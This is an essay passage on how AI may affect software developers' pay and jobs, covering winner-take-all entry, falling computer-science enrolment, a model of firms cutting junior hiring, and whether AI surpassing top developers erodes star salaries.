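The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that markets with a few huge prizes attract too many people. Contestants tend to overestimate their chances, and they ignore how their entry lowers everyone else's.

Suppose five developers will earn $1.4 million each, everyone else who enters the occupation will earn $80,000, and all of them could earn $120,000 in another career. If everyone has the same chance of winning, people will keep entering until there are 165 developers and average pay has fallen to $120,000. If they think their chances are twice as good as they are, 330 will enter and earn $100,000 on average. The extra entrants may improve the quality of the winners, but most of the 330 would have earned more elsewhere.

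American students are moving the other way. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes colleges that expanded during the boom and are now losing students. One is the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, where the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 the next year.

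This decline counts against the idea that news of enormous pay packages is drawing large numbers of people into programming. Students seem to care more about how hard it is to get a first job. Some may still be competing for the same jobs by studying data science or data analytics instead. Those programmes are growing and had nearly 80,000 students by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. AI isn't the only possible reason for the decline. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

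Students choose a field years before they look for work. Someone who started a four-year computing degree in 2022, when employers were still competing for developers, graduated into the much weaker market of 2026. Students who avoid computing now won't be among the graduates looking for developer jobs around 2030. If demand has recovered by then, a shortage of graduates could raise starting pay and narrow the gap between beginners and experienced developers.

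### Firms that stop training juniors

Employers face a similar delay, because the juniors they hire today are their future seniors. In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) model firms with a fixed number of tasks and two kinds of worker. Seniors complete more tasks than juniors, and some juniors become seniors each year.

Suppose a firm has 200 tasks, 50 seniors who do two each and 100 juniors who do one each. A fifth of each group leaves every year, and one in eight of the remaining juniors becomes a senior. Ten seniors leave and ten juniors replace them, so the number of seniors stays the same. Then AI lets each senior do three tasks. The 50 seniors now do 150, and the firm needs only 50 juniors. But with half as many juniors, the firm promotes half as many, so the next year it has only 45 seniors and needs 65 juniors. It eventually settles at 40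 seniors and 80 juniors, the same ratio of two juniors to each senior as before.

Junior jobs fall by half and then recover most of the loss, but the recovery does little for people who needed a first job in the year of the cut, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". If seniors' advantage is larger or juniors learn faster, the firm can swing repeatedly between having too many seniors and too few. Total employment can also rise if lower costs bring in enough new firms and customers.

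The effect on pay depends on what AI improves. In the basic version of the model, one senior can always be replaced by enough juniors, so their pay ratio equals the ratio of their output:

| What AI improves | Senior pay | Junior pay | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors' output | up | down | wider |
| Juniors' output | down | up | narrower |
| How fast juniors learn | down | down | unchanged |

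Juniors' pay falls when seniors become more productive because people take junior jobs partly to get senior ones later. When senior jobs pay more, people will accept less to get started. In the example, the ratio of senior to junior pay would rise from 2 to 3. These results change if seniors and juniors need each other, as when seniors design a system and juniors build it. In the version of the model that allows for this, higher output from either group has no lasting effect on pay, while faster learning narrows the gap. A temporary shortage of seniors raises their relative pay, as Phoenix's argument would suggest.

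Friebel and colleagues compared the model with American job adverts. Between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025, technology companies advertised fewer junior jobs for each senior one, but the gap between their advertised salaries narrowed. This is the opposite of what the model predicts if AI mainly made seniors more productive. It fits the version in which juniors learn faster and the two groups need each other. The gap could also have narrowed because companies stopped advertising their worst-paid junior jobs. Advertised salaries also exclude shares, so they would leave out much of the pay of any stars.

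### If models pass the best developers too

A winner-take-most market might not last long, because the premium for being better than the best AI model disappears once a model catches up. If a new model could do everything that the five developers on $1.4 million do, for $50,000 a year each, no employer would keep paying them $1.4 million. The period of extreme pay would begin when models had passed most developers and end when they had passed the rest. This period could be short, since a model is already more efficient than human experts on one test of choosing AI experiments.

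Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that deciding what to build and answering for the result are harder to automate than coding. A bank may want a named person to approve changes to its payment system even if an AI model makes fewer mistakes than that person. Customers and owners also have to decide what they want, and a model's programming skill doesn't give it the right to decide for them.

I find this a better argument for the survival of jobs than for the survival of very high pay.

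Approving changes carries responsibility, but many people could do it, so competition would hold down the pay. A licence to approve software, like those in some other branches of engineering, would raise pay for everyone who held one, not just a few stars. If people can't spot the model's mistakes, employers may also come to see human approval as a formality and pay less for it.

Some people could still get very rich by choosing what to build. When every company can build almost anything it can describe, a person who knows what millions of customers will want has a large advantage, and software can still reach all of them. But that person need not be a developer, and would probably earn most of the money by owning part of the company, so little of it would appear in developers' pay records.
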